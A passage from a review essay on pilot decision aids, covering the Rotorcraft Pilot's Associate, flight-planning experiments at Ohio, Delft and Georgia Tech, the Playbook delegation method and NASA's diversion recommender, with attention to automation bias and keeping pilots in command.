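Other explanations fit the same ratings. The pilots described the CIM as almost always predictable, and predictable mistakes are easy to tolerate even if nobody can correct their cause. A wrong page or a badly placed window may also have been easy to fix by hand. And because the estimator handled only one task, the pilots had far fewer wrong inferences to correct than they would have had with the complete system.

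To separate these explanations, an experiment would need three groups of crews: one flying with the associate but no buttons, one with buttons that displayed the task but did nothing when pressed, and one with the real design. Comparing the first two groups would show the value of seeing the inference, and comparing the last two would show the value of correcting it. It would also help to record how often pilots pressed the buttons, and whether they did so when the estimator was wrong. I expect visibility to matter, but the RPA simulations cannot confirm it.

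Miller's other evidence is that all eight pilots left every CIM behaviour switched on throughout their full missions with the associate. He took this as a sign of trust, and it may well be one, but the pilots may also have left the behaviours on because they had come to evaluate them, or because people often keep a system's initial settings.

Miller and Riley described earlier experiments that give another reason for caution. Students and airline pilots played a simple computer game with two simultaneous tasks, one of which they could hand over to automation that sometimes failed. The students soon stopped using the automation when it failed, but more than a third of the airline pilots kept using it throughout the failures. Playing a game is very different from flying, but the result shows that professional pilots can leave automation on while it is performing badly.

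### Could crews trust an electronic crew member?

The idea of software as a member of the crew was already controversial. When US Air Force representatives presented it at meetings in London and Swansea in April 1987, audiences asked whether the pilot would always be in charge, whether pilot and software could be called a team and why anyone would still need a pilot. These questions led to a series of international workshops on the "human-electronic crew". The first, in 1988, was about whether human and machine could work together. The second, held at Ingolstadt in Germany in 1990, was about whether the team was maturing, and its proceedings are in Wright Laboratory's *The Human-Electronic Crew* (1992). The third, at Cambridge in 1994, addressed the question "Can we trust the team?"

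Aircrew at Cambridge did not object to an electronic crew member as long as it never surprised them and they were always in charge. They wanted information relevant to their own decision criteria, and feared becoming button pushers. In their summary, the organisers doubted that information alone would be enough, because missions were growing more complex while crews were shrinking.

The keynote speaker, an RAF group captain, wanted future systems to share the intellectual work of the mission but insisted that humans should command. He argued that nobody could build an electronic equivalent of the human brain while experts still disagreed on a model of human intelligence, and that computers could not match human ingenuity in unexpected situations. The second point is the brittleness argument again, and it applies especially to an intent estimator. Templates contain the responses that designers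 expect, so a crew's ingenious response to an unforeseen situation may match no template, or the wrong one.

With two pilots, "in charge" also needed a definition. Miller and Riley pointed out that to help one pilot, the associate might have to give the other instructions. They proposed that it serve each pilot within that pilot's area of authority and follow the chain of command when the pilots' goals conflicted. It would also have to make clear whether an instruction came from the senior pilot or was its own suggestion. The 1998 simulations did not test this because they left out the division of tasks.

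### From flight tests to other programmes

Aviation Week's *Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate completes first flight in Apache Longbow* reported that the RPA first flew on 2 October 1998, for about two hours, in a modified Apache Longbow. Flight International described a version that also accepted voice commands, with full demonstration flights planned at the Yuma proving ground for January 1999. Miller and Dorneich put the programme's total at over 90 test flights. The Army and Boeing considered the system ready for operational aircraft, according to Aviation Week's *Apache Tests Power*.

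Later work mostly reused parts of the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate. Boeing and the Army used its decision-aiding technology in the Warfighter's Associate and the Mobile Commander's Associate, which helped helicopter crews work with drones. As late as 2006, Miller and Dorneich named Microsoft's Office Assistant, the animated paper clip, as the most fully deployed associate system to date.

They warned the next generation of designers, who hoped to adapt displays to a pilot's measured mental state, against relying too heavily on inferred state or intent. They recommended letting users authorise a display change, giving them notice of it and making it quick to reverse. Miller also worked on Playbook, which drew on the associate projects but had the pilot name the plan.

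## Flight-planning aids that suggest a route or show the options

The Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate mostly rearranged the crew's screens. An aid that plans routes comes closer to making the decision itself. It can propose one route for the crew to accept or reject, or it can show the possible routes with the drawbacks of each and let the crew choose. Experiments by researchers in Ohio, at Delft University of Technology and at Georgia Tech give less support than one might expect to the argument that pilots who can see the options should be harder to mislead when the aid is wrong.

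### One planning tool in three versions

*Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* (Layton, Smith and McCoy, 1994) tested a tool for rerouting an airliner in flight, for example around a storm. One screen showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its route, the current weather and a one-hour forecast. A second screen listed the legs of a route and compared up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance.

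The tool came in three versions, all of which gave pilots the same weather data. In the sketching version, pilots clicked on navigation points to draw a route, and the computer filled in altitudes, fuel and times. The search version added a function that found the shortest route within limits the pilot set for turbulence, precipitation and destination. The automatic version included all of this and, as soon as the computer detected a problem with the planned route, suggested an alternative that it predicted would be free of turbulence and precipitation. Pilots could still change the limits or sketch their own route.

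The thirty airline pilots who took part averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The researchers randomly assigned ten to each version, trained them for about an hour and a half, and had them talk through their reasoning as they dealt with the same four storms.

The third storm tested how pilots responded to poor advice. On a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, scattered thunderstorms along the route reached as high as 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The computer treated the weather forecast as certain. Under its strict default limits, it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms, although summer storms in Texas are volatile and these two might have merged. If a pilot changed the limits to allow light turbulence and precipitation, the computer found a more sensible route to the west.

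One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose the eastern route, as did three with the search version and four with the automatic version. *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, a longer report on the experiment by Smith, McCoy and colleagues, says that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan, but four pilots against one is weak evidence. If the design made no difference, groups of ten would differ by at least this much about 30 per cent of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The other storms provide firmer evidence that the suggestion changed how pilots worked.

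### What pilots stopped looking at

There were several reasonable ways around the first storm, on a flight from Portland to Northbrook, and all 30 pilots passed north of it. Nine of the ten pilots with the search version and nine of the ten with the automatic version took the computer's route. Only two of the pilots who sketched routes took it, while six chose one that stayed farther from the storm.

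Layton and colleagues traced this difference to a single navigation point. Sketchers had to build their route leg by leg, and at this point they had to decide whether to turn towards the destination or keep going past the storm. They zoomed in to decide and saw that an early turn would pass near the forecast storm. Several then asked what would happen if the storm moved farther than predicted. Most of the pilots with a computed route looked at it only on the national map, saw that it cleared the weather and accepted it. They could have zoomed in too, but nothing in their task prompted them to.

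For this reason the researchers thought "overreliance" too shallow an explanation. On the Cheyenne flight, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes in more than one direction, compared with five of the sketchers and three of the pilots with the search version. Several of those with the automatic version produced the western route but rejected it solely because it had moderate turbulence at some altitudes in its last third. They then chose the eastern route without examining the uncertainty of its weather as closely. One said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

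Sketching also led to mistakes. The sketcher who chose the eastern route kept picking the next point that looked clear of the nearest storm, and never compared the eastern and western routes as a whole. Another flew all the way around the weather and used 24 per cent more fuel than the western route required. Some pilots planned the first part of the flight on the forecast map when they needed the current one, apparently without noticing which map they had open.

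Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, describe keeping a person "in the loop" as the typical safeguard against the failures of brittle software. The pilots on the Cheyenne flight were in the loop in every version, but how well they guarded against those failures depended on what they had examined before they decided.

### Three displays for a helicopter

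*Human-automation interaction for helicopter flight* (Friesen, Borst and colleagues, 2022) compared an aid that suggests a route with a constraint-based display, which shows all workable solutions without proposing one. Constraint-based displays come from ecological interface design, an approach that makes the limits on an operator's actions visible. These limits can be physical, like terrain or bad weather, or procedural, like a minimum safe altitude.

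Eight helicopter pilots in Delft's simulator flew to three targets in turn. They had to avoid circular patches of bad weather and had enough reserve fuel for only four kilometres of detours. Each pilot flew two courses with each of three displays.

The baseline display was a plain map of the helicopter, the targets and the bad weather, with straight lines to the targets and their distances. The two experimental displays added the results of a calculation that considered only routes with a single turn. It laid a grid of 201 by 101 possible turning points over the area ahead, ruled out every point whose route would enter bad weather, and worked out how much distance each remaining point added.

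The advisory display used this calculation to draw the shortest safe route and give its extra distance. The constraint-based display shaded the area that contained all the safe turning points and drew ellipses around the direct path, one for each extra kilometre. If the target is *D* kilometres away and a detour adds *k*, the distances from the helicopter to the turning point and from there to the target must add up to *D* + *k*, so the possible turning points form an ellipse with the helicopter and the target as its foci. For a target 10 kilometres away, a pilot can swing out by up to 2.3 kilometres to either side with one extra kilometre, and by up to 4.9 with four.

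The display drew an ellipse for each later leg, showing the longest detour that the remaining fuel would allow. To set a turning point, the pilot picked an ellipse with a button and aimed the helicopter's nose at a place on it.

On the second leg of each course, the researchers set up a situation the calculation could not handle. On one course, the shortest route led through a gap between two patches of weather and needed two turns, so neither experimental display included it. On the other, a new patch of weather appeared on the map, but the calculation did not account for it and the suggested route ran straight through it.

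| Display | Pilots who used the gap | Best decisions in both situations |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8 of 8 | 14 of 16 |
| Advisory | 2 of 8 | 6 of 16 |
| Constraint-based | 7 of 8 | 14 of 16 |

When the new patch appeared, four of the eight pilots with the advisory display went around it on the side the display had suggested, which was the longer way. None of them flew into the bad weather, but their poor decisions added distance and used more fuel. The decisions also affected how the pilots judged their fuel reserves. Of the seven pilots with usable fuel estimates, three wrongly thought they could finish this leg. One pilot made that mistake with the constraint-based display, and none did with the baseline.

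Eight pilots are too few to say how large the effect would be elsewhere. Each pilot made two of the 16 decisions for each display, so the decisions provide less information than they would from 16 separate pilots. The difference in the gap situation was statistically significant, but the difference in the situation with new weather fell short of the stricter threshold the researchers used because they were running several tests. Five of the pilots held only private licences, and all eight had little time to learn the two unfamiliar displays.

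Friesen and colleagues also made the situations easy on purpose, so that pilots could spot a better route than the software's. They argue that a suggestion would do even more harm in complicated conditions. It may, but pilots in those conditions might also miss the better route with a plain map, which would reduce the advisory display's disadvantage.

### The display that pilots preferred

The pilots rated the advisory display highest overall. Its ratings stayed high in the new-weather situation, where its route was visibly wrong. The researchers had expected pilots to prefer the constraint-based display there because its ellipses still gave correct distances.

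Part of the explanation is that most pilots did not know they had chosen badly. A pilot who never notices the gap has no reason to mark down the display that led him around it. But this cannot explain the ratings in the new weather, when everyone could see that the suggested line crossed a red circle. The researchers think that even a wrong line gave pilots a convenient starting point, which matters to someone whose hands are busy flying a helicopter. The constraint-based display asked more of them. Pilots found it hard to learn, and one complained that "you must calculate and do too much." (The standard workload questionnaire showed no significant difference between the displays.)

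Pilots' ratings are therefore poor evidence that an aid improves decisions, and most of what Miller reported about the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate was ratings. Preference and performance do sometimes match, though. In one of the Georgia Tech experiments, pilots performed worst with the aid they liked least.

### Emergency plans at Georgia Tech

*Techniques For Improving Pilot Recovery From System Failures* (Pritchett, 2001) reports on the Emergency Flight Planner, which helps pilots work out a path to the runway after something has gone wrong. A plan is a list of actions, such as "descend to 8,000 feet", each with a time or place to begin. The software used the list to simulate the rest of the flight and drew the path, showing in red any part that exceeded the aircraft's limits.

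Twelve airline pilots used the planner in a desktop simulation of a Boeing 747-400. Each flew two emergencies with paper charts only, two with an empty planner where they could enter a plan, and two with a planner that already held a workable plan. They could accept, change, delete or ignore the ready-made plan. They had 15 minutes to plan and then flew the approach.

The empty planner, which let pilots check the consequences of their own ideas, did worst of the three conditions. The plans that pilots entered took an average of a minute and a half longer to fly than the ready-made ones, and pilots landed later than with either charts or a ready-made plan. They also reported a higher workload while planning. Part of the problem was the keyboard, which pilots found cumbersome and sometimes confusing. Pritchett combined the pilots' comparisons into one preference score, which gave 68 per cent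 to the ready-made plan, 21 per cent to the charts and 11 per cent to the empty planner. But pilots did not land significantly sooner with a ready-made plan than with charts.

Pilots did not always fly the ready-made plan. Some said they were unsure whether it was valid or how the software had produced it. Pritchett judged use of the planner by comparing the path each pilot flew with the path in the software, but did not report how many pilots edited a plan before flying it. The experiment therefore shows that pilots will reject a plan, but not whether they will correct one.

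The pilots had at least one good reason to want to change the ready-made plans, which kept within all published speed limits. In urgent cases such as a cargo fire, several pilots deliberately exceeded the limit for flying with the flaps out to land sooner. They were more cautious after failures that affected the aircraft's handling. A planner with a single fixed set of limits would suit only some of these emergencies.

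Each pilot then flew a seventh emergency in which the planner was faulty. The aircraft had lost an aileron and turned poorly to the left, but the software's model had the sides reversed. Three of the four pilots who followed the planner's path overshot the radio beam that marks the runway's centreline, compared with two of the eight who did not follow it. Overshooting after following the plan added about three minutes and twelve nautical miles on average. The pilots could inspect every action in the plan and the whole predicted path, but, as with the A310's fuel prediction, the error was in the model of the aircraft, which no display showed.

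A second experiment in the same report tested a failure alert with twelve Army helicopter pilots. At the end of a series of simulated failures, an added display showed an instruction to shut down engine 2 when engine 1 was failing. The cockpit instruments contradicted the display. Five pilots disregarded it and handled the failure correctly. Four shut down the good engine without checking and crashed. Two began to follow the display and then corrected themselves. One reduced power on the good engine, could not resolve the conflict and landed.

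A later Georgia Tech aid offered a ranked list, which falls between suggesting one option and showing them all. In *Development and Evaluation of an Automated Path Planning Aid*, Watts, Christmann and colleagues (2012) gave eight airline pilots a list of possible landing sites, each with an overall score. Pilots could open a page that broke the score down by criteria such as weather and runway length. One version also had a dial that filtered the sites by type, to let pilots tell the aid how severe the emergency was.

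In most cases pilots chose better sites with the dial. They took longer to decide on average, but decided faster in unfamiliar emergencies such as a stuck rudder. These results are encouraging for adjustable settings. However, the same expert supplied both the scores on the display and the ranking that Watts and colleagues used to judge the pilots' choices. The aid was therefore right by definition, and the experiment could not show what pilots would do with a bad ranking.

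### Does seeing the options protect against bad advice?

The Delft totals of 14 and 6 suggest the answer is yes, but seven of the eight pilots took a route that the constraint-based display did not show them. That route went through the gap between the two patches of weather, and the display showed only routes with one turn. Pilots did equally well with the plain map, which showed no computed options. Neither display gave the pilots a finished answer, so they had to study the weather, as did the sketchers in Ohio.

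Seeing alternatives did not always help either. Nine of the ten Ohio pilots with the automatic version explored more than one direction on the Cheyenne flight, but four of the ten still chose the poor route. The Army pilots who crashed had the correct readings in front of them. These results better fit a narrower claim, that pilots resist bad advice when they have had to work out part of the answer themselves. This is still a conjecture, because none of these experiments compared the same suggestion shown before and after pilots had made their own plan.

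The main defence of suggestions is that they save time and fuel when they are right, and a decent aid is right most of the time. Results from the second Ohio storm, on a flight from Oakland to Joliet, support this. Four of the ten sketchers passed south of the storm, into headwinds that three of them had not looked up. Their routes took about eight minutes longer and burned about 3 per cent more fuel than the northern ones. All ten pilots with the automatic version went north. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder summarise the Ohio work similarly, saying that the tool improved average performance but occasionally made some users' choices worse.

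The result at Delft was similar. On the course without new weather, pilots with the advisory display never overestimated how far their fuel would take them. They did so four times with the baseline and five times with the constraint-based display.

These savings are in the air, and there is much less evidence that a suggestion helps a crew decide faster, which is what they would want in an emergency. Pritchett gave every pilot the same 15 minutes to plan, and Friesen and colleagues did not measure how long their pilots took to choose.

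Whether automatic suggestions are worth the risk depends on how often the aid is wrong and how badly, and a pilot cannot learn either from a run of good suggestions. Suppose that 99 flights in 100 resemble the one from Oakland and one resembles the one from Cheyenne. On the Ohio figures, automatic suggestions would spare four pilots in ten an eight-minute detour on the 99 flights, saving about 317 minutes in total. On the remaining flight, they would raise the chance of a route between two severe storms from 10 to 40 per cent. That is one extra flight between the storms for every 18 hours saved, which no airline would accept. If only one suggestion in 10,000 were as poor, there would be one extra flight for every 1,800 hours saved, roughly. These numbers are only illustrative, because groups of ten are far too small for anyone to rely on them.

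An easy compromise would be to show the suggestion only when the pilot asks for it. The search version of the Ohio tool worked that way, but three of its ten users still took the eastern route.

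## Playbook: plays that pilots call and modify

With Playbook, a pilot hands work to automation by calling a named plan, or play, and adding as much detail as the situation needs. Planning software fills in the rest. Playbook therefore falls between the sketching and automatic versions of the Ohio tool. If pilots resist bad advice better when they have worked out part of the answer themselves, letting them settle part of the plan ought to help.

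Christopher Miller, who had worked on the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, developed the playbook method with the psychologist Raja Parasuraman and others. *A Playbook Interface for Mixed Initiative Control of Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Teams* (Miller, Funk and colleagues, 2002) took the idea from team sports. A quarterback can direct a whole team with a few words because every player has learned the play and can adapt it to what the other side does. The prototype was for people controlling several armed drones. Each drone over Afghanistan reportedly needed four or five controllers at the time, and DARPA, which ran the research programme, wanted one person to control at least five drones in a realistic simulation. NASA later adopted plays for a tool that recommends diversions.

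### A task tree shared by people and software

A short command works only if the software expands it into roughly what the pilot had in mind. Playbook defines its commands in a shared task model, a tree of the tasks the automation can perform. In Miller and colleagues' example, a ground attack always consists of a flight to the target area, an attack and a flight out. Suppressing the enemy's air defences is optional, but a plan that includes it must use one of three listed methods. The tree also fixes the order of some tasks. For example, take-off comes first, and any aircraft that assemble must do so before flying to the objective.

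To make a plan, a person chooses between branches of the tree and fills in values such as a place or a time. They can also require or forbid a particular task or aircraft. They can stop at any level of detail. Nobody would want to specify every detail, since a complete plan would contain entries like a flap setting of 3.17 degrees at 13:42:27.16.

The planner then works on the unfinished plan:

1. While the person is still choosing, it checks whether the plan can reach its goal with the time and resources available.
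2. It can grey out options that earlier choices have made impossible.
3. When the person hands the plan over, it adds the missing steps and leaves the person's own choices as they are. If several completions would work, it picks one by how much they use of the available resources.
4. If no completion would work, it reports why.

In the 2002 prototype, a user who chose "airfield denial" had to supply a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point. They could then press "Finish Plan" or keep choosing subtasks themselves. Miller and colleagues often reserved certain choices, such as the target, for people even when the software could have made them. The prototype was a ground-based tool for planning missions, though its designers thought a modified interface would also work in flight.

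Miller and colleagues promise a plan that is feasible within the planner's "constraint knowledge", so the planner's check is only as reliable as its model of the aircraft. A planner that used the A310's fuel calculation would have accepted a diversion to Munich with the landing gear down.

### How much authority goes with a task

A pilot who delegates a task must also decide how much freedom to give the software. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) explains that a supervisor can delegate more by giving a broader task, requiring less approval, or allowing the use of more resources. For example, someone arranging a business trip might ask an assistant only to get them to Los Angeles on Monday, or might specify the booking site, a non-stop flight and a hire car. They can also decide whether the assistant must check with them before buying the ticket and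 how much it may spend.

Miller proposed seven levels of authority:

| Level | What the software may do with the task |
|---|---|
| Full | Plan it and carry it out without reporting |
| Inform | Plan it, carry it out and report what it did |
| Override | Start work, while the human can step in at any time |
| Approval | Make a plan, then wait for consent before carrying it out |
| Recommend | Propose plans, while the human decides what happens and who does it |
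| Monitor | Check the human's own planning and suggest improvements |
| None | Nothing |

Each subtask can have its own level of authority. During a diversion, for example, a pilot might let the software send the new arrival time to the airline with "inform" authority but require approval for the route. Earlier versions of Playbook mostly used one arrangement, in which the software could make any plan within the human's constraints and submitted it for approval before or during execution.

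The timing matters in a cockpit because a pilot who steps in after the aircraft has started a turn or a descent is interrupting a plan rather than approving one. Miller warns that stepping in at the "override" level may come too late or make the system unstable.

Software can also block something the human wants. In *Joint ISR Collab with Autonomous Pilots*, Agbeyibor (2024) studied how a surveillance crew might work with an autonomous pilot aboard the same aircraft. Participants disliked a mode in which the software could reject their input, because it did not explain its decisions. Their clear favourite left them in full control of navigation while the software kept the aircraft out of range of enemy weapons. That mode also restricted what the aircraft would do, so participants evidently welcomed a limit they understood and wanted. This is a good reason for a planner to name the constraint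 blocking a request.

### A diversion from call to execution

The following example is constructed, and the airport, the waypoint and all the figures are invented. An airliner with 3,000 kilograms of fuel is cruising at 36,000 feet when a passenger falls seriously ill. The pilot calls the play "Divert" and enters only the reason, a medical emergency. The play has this task tree:

- Divert
  - Choose an airport and runway
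  - Fly there
    - Follow a route
    - Descend, either normally or more steeply with speedbrakes
    - Hold (optional)
  - Prepare the landing
    - Calculate the landing distance
    - Set up the approach
  - Inform the controller, the cabin crew and the airline

The planner picks Northfield, a sea-level airport 150 nautical miles away along the route. Its runway will close for snow clearing in 28 minutes. A normal descent takes 3 miles for every 1,000 feet, or 108 miles in all, so it must begin 42 miles from the aircraft's present position. At 7.5 miles a minute in cruise and an average of 5 in the descent, the flight will take 27.2 minutes. The engines burn 40 kilograms a minute in cruise and 10 in the descent, which leaves 2,560 kilograms on landing. (The example ignores wind and the extra power needed on the final approach.)

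The pilot has just heard another crew report severe turbulence at lower altitudes before a waypoint called TARNO, which is 90 miles from the runway. The planner has no access to that radio call, so the pilot adds one instruction to the play, "no descent before TARNO", and leaves everything else unspecified.

Only 90 miles now remain for a descent that needs 108, so the planner has to lengthen the route by 18 miles. That puts the landing 29.6 minutes away, after the runway has closed. The planner cannot complete the plan and should report that, with a normal descent from TARNO, the aircraft would arrive 1.6 minutes too late. If it reported only "plan infeasible", the pilot would have to work out which condition to relax.

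The pilot has several options. The pilot can ask the tower to keep the snowploughs waiting, but the planner cannot assume the tower will agree. Another airport might be suitable. The pilot could also allow the speedbrakes, which this play uses only with the pilot's consent because they make the descent less comfortable. With speedbrakes, the aircraft needs 2.5 miles per 1,000 feet, or exactly 90 miles in total.

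| Version of the plan | Distance | Time to landing | Fuel on landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first called | 150 miles | 27.2 minutes | 2,560 kg |
| No descent before TARNO | 168 miles | 29.6 minutes | 2,464 kg |
| The same, with speedbrakes | 150 miles | 26.0 minutes | 2,500 kg |

When the pilot allows the speedbrakes, the planner recalculates the start of the descent, the arrival time and the fuel, and then whatever depends on them, such as the time the cabin crew have to prepare. The runway and the approach stay the same. Before the new plan is approved, the display should show the old and new values side by side and mark which parts the pilot fixed and which the planner chose. Otherwise a colleague reading the plan ten minutes later may mistake the pilot's "no descent before TARNO" for a quirk of the software and remove it.

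After the pilot approves the plan, the autopilot flies it and the software makes small corrections for wind. If a correction would break one of the pilot's conditions, or if the runway closes early, the software should return the plan to the pilot and explain why.

All the changes in this example were to settings for one flight. Saving the result as a new play called "Divert above turbulence" would change the stored plans. Giving the aircraft's automation a new capability would require new code.

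### Twenty pilots and an automated co-pilot

Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa (2021) tested a Playbook interface with twenty pilots in a modular flight simulator. The simulated airliner had one human pilot and an autonomous system in place of the second. During the flight, the pilot could call and modify plays and move tasks to and from the automated co-pilot. The researchers wanted to learn how pilots reacted after hands-on experience and how the arrangement compared with flying alongside another human.

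Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023), in *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies to develop human-autonomy teaming requirements*, describe how the design grew out of 33 requirements for such a cockpit, which the team derived from the literature and interviews with four licensed pilots. The pilots they consulted stressed judgement. A captain can assume that a human first officer has reached a certain standard, because both have had similar training, but has no such basis for assessing software.

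In the simulator, the pilots became supervisors. They were willing to give the automated co-pilot as many tasks as possible, and because they could, they did not think their workload would be much higher than in a two-pilot cockpit. They relied on the Playbook screen to see what the co-pilot was doing and why. They liked the interface for working with the co-pilot but wanted the co-pilot to take a larger part in decisions, as a human would. Even pilots whose opinion of automated co-pilots improved after the experiment preferred to fly with a person.

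From the interviews, Tokadlı and colleagues identified four skills that such a system needs:

- Communication is the exchange of information. In the diversion above, the planner would have to state that the aircraft will reach the runway too late.
- Coordination fits together tasks that depend on each other, so that the cabin crew hear the new arrival time once it has changed.
- Cooperation is working towards the team's goal. One test would be whether the software looks for a plan that meets the pilot's condition before reporting that there is none.
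- Cognition, in this list, means a shared understanding of the task, such as what "Divert" includes.

The examples are only illustrations, but they suggest that a good planner with a clear display could supply much of this without resembling a person. The researchers put more weight on human-like communication, which they considered critical to making decisions together. But Tokadlı and Dorneich themselves note that human-like looks and behaviour raise people's expectations, and that trust and use decline over time if the system fails to meet them. Pilots could well be disappointed by a co-pilot that converses like a colleague if its planning is no better than a flight management computer's.

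These findings are the pilots' opinions of the system, which, as at Delft, are weak evidence that it improves their decisions. The pilots' wish to hand over everything they could also fits poorly with the theory behind Playbook, because Miller and colleagues expected most of its benefits to come from people staying engaged in creating, reviewing and monitoring plans.

### When no play fits

A library of plays covers only the situations its authors anticipated, so the system can become brittle again in a new way. Sometimes no play covers what the crew needs to do. A play that almost fits may be worse, because a pilot in a hurry is likely to call it anyway.

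By 2011, researchers had completed three experiments in a US Army-sponsored series on situations that plays fit poorly. They already had evidence that plays help in the situations they are written for, and they wanted to know whether using plays causes problems when the fit is poor. They considered four possible causes. People might become complacent and stop watching closely, come to expect that a play will always be available, lose practice in doing the job by hand, or favour the automated option just because it is there (automation bias).

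Lost practice and bias would show up differently in a cockpit. A pilot who has lost practice recognises at once that no play fits, but then flies the diversion slowly or badly. A biased pilot calls "Divert" for a cargo fire, although the play's speed limits may be too low for a fire. Manual practice would help the first pilot but do little for the second, who needs to see the play's limits before calling it.

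Practising with plays may make people worse at handling an event for which there is no good play. An experiment can detect this only by comparing people who have practised with plays and people who never had them, in such an event. Good results in the situations that plays were written for are not evidence either way. If the experiment records only the total time, researchers can't distinguish slow recognition from slow flying. The Army's three experiments covered some of the kinds of poor fit that the researchers had listed and left others for later, so they could not rule out harm in general.

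Pritchett's empty planner, which did worse than paper charts, resembled a Playbook with no suitable play. The comparison is rough because the keyboard was clumsy and she did not test pilots who had grown used to ready-made plans and then lost them. Still, the result suggests that a crew with no suitable play should be able to set the planner aside and fly by ordinary means, and should practise doing so.

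### Does delegation add work at the worst moment?

The main objection to Playbook is that giving it instructions takes work. When an engine fails, the pilot has to choose a play, decide how much detail to add, enter it, read the resulting plan and approve it. An aid that simply displayed an answer would remove most of these steps. Pritchett's results with the empty planner support the objection.

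Supporters reply that the detail is optional. A pilot with ten seconds can call "Divert" and accept the result, while one with ten minutes can specify the runway, the route and the start of the descent. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that the short version gives the pilot less control over how the automation carries out the play.

The reply answers the complaint about workload but gives up some of Playbook's appeal. A pilot who calls "Divert" with no further detail receives a finished plan and may accept a poor one, as some users of the Ohio tool's automatic version did. The busiest pilots have the most reason to use the short command, so they work out the least of the plan themselves. Requiring one decision that makes the pilot look at the situation, such as choosing the airport, might help even in the shortest call. This would add several seconds, and nobody seems to have tested it.

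The other reply is that crews can prepare plays beforehand. Before crossing a mountain range, they might store a diversion for each stretch of the route, choosing the airports and minimum altitudes while they have time to think. In an emergency they would call the stored play and check only what had changed. This answer is more convincing because the pilots still do the thinking themselves, before the emergency. But conditions can change after a play is stored, such as when fog closes an airport, so the planner would have to keep rechecking the plays and warn the crew when one no longer works. Stored plays may also save little time, since Pritchett's ready-made plans saved no significant time over paper charts.

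How the software displays its work also affects workload. Tokadlı and Dorneich describe an experiment in which 44 people used an automated assistant to deal with problems on a simulated Mars station. One version of the assistant reported everything through a single panel of text and speech, while the other gave the same information and also showed its actions graphically throughout the interface. People were faster with the single panel when the task load was low, but faster with the graphics when it was high, because they spent less effort working out what the assistant was doing. A cockpit designer who tested a play screen only in quiet cruise could therefore choose a display that slows pilots down when they are busy.

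Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, found that people used automation more accurately when it showed more of its workings, but were no more accurate when they set the amount themselves than when it was fixed. Letting pilots choose how much of the planner's reasoning they see is therefore hard to justify, since it gives a busy crew another choice to make with no gain in accuracy. Designers would do better to find a good standard display and let pilots vary the detail in the instructions they give.

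### Who may write a play

Miller and colleagues expected many users to need new plays, which they could write from scratch or make by saving a plan they had already built. They compared this to developing plays in the locker room between games, and thought it might need separate tools. The prototype offered three top-level plays (interdiction, airfield denial and suppression of enemy air defences), but did not yet have tools for users to define others.

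They also thought that different people should work at different levels of the tree. A senior commander with many aircraft might be restricted to broad tasks, while a junior one might give detailed orders and review every step. An airline would probably want a different division. Its pilots could change a play for the flight they are on, and its training captains could write the plays that every crew uses. (What an airline may change without the authority's approval is a matter for certification.)

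As a first check, the planner can reject a new play that needs more fuel than the aircraft has, or that puts the approach before the descent. It cannot determine whether the play is wise, or whether the fuel model is right for an aircraft with a damaged wing. Finding such faults requires simulator trials, including some in which the play is a tempting but bad choice, and review by pilots who did not write it.

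Plays work in sport because everyone on the team has learned the same ones. If a captain edits "Divert" and saves it under the old name, the next first officer to call it may get a plan they did not ask for, much as the pilot near Cali did after entering the letter R. An edited play should have its own name and show who changed it, when, and how it differs from the original.

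## NASA's diversion recommender and how operators adjust it

NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP) ranks airports for an aircraft that cannot continue to its destination. The operator starts it by calling a play and can then change how much each factor counts in the ranking. This takes less work than building a plan, because the operator only has to decide what matters most.

The planner began as a cockpit aid to help pilots decide where to land after regaining control of a damaged aircraft (Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, 2009, *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*). It ranked landing sites by expected loss of life among passengers, crew and people on the ground (Dao, Koltai and colleagues, 2015, *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations*). Pilots saw the list on the control display unit, whose small screen had room for only two-letter codes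 as explanations. For example, "CE" meant that the cloud ceiling was close to the minimum for the approach.

NASA later moved the planner to a ground station. It was studying whether airliners could fly with one pilot, mainly to save money, and wanted an operator on the ground to help when something went wrong. Brandt, Russell and colleagues explain in their slides, *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, that time and safety mattered most in the serious emergencies the original planner was for. The ACFP also handles bad weather, sick passengers and minor failures, where fuel and passenger services matter more, so somebody has to decide how much weight to give each factor.

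### What the planner scores

The ACFP assesses runways within 200 nautical miles of the aircraft, according to *Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement in the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner* (Sadler, Battiste and colleagues, 2016). For the flight to each runway, it accounts for distance, turns, terrain and weather. For the approach, it compares the weather with the published minimums and checks how many people live under the path, in case of a crash. For the landing, it accounts for the runway's length, width, surface and braking conditions, as well as the crosswind and the aircraft's landing speed.

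The planner uses these data to estimate a risk for each runway. In Sadler and colleagues' experiment, operators saw the estimate in a sentence that gave, for example, a 55 per cent chance of completing the approach and landing. The other 45 per cent is the chance of having to break off the approach, but it is easy to misread as the chance of crashing.

A later version showed risk as one of six factors, alongside fuel, arrival time, distance, services and medical care. *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) states that the planner combines its evaluations into an overall score but gives no formula.

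### From complaints to sliders

Operators of the early ground version could see how it ranked airports, but often not why. Dao and colleagues had 35 airline pilots use it in simulated emergencies, and in 27 per cent of the trials the pilots did not report understanding why the top airport was first. "No clue why the recommendations were picked," one wrote. *Human-Automation Teaming* (Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, 2018), an overview of six NASA experiments, quotes a participant in a later test who could not tell whether the tool prioritised weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement.

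NASA's response was human-autonomy teaming, which treats the software as a team member that shares tasks and communicates in both directions. Brandt and colleagues describe what this added to the ground station:

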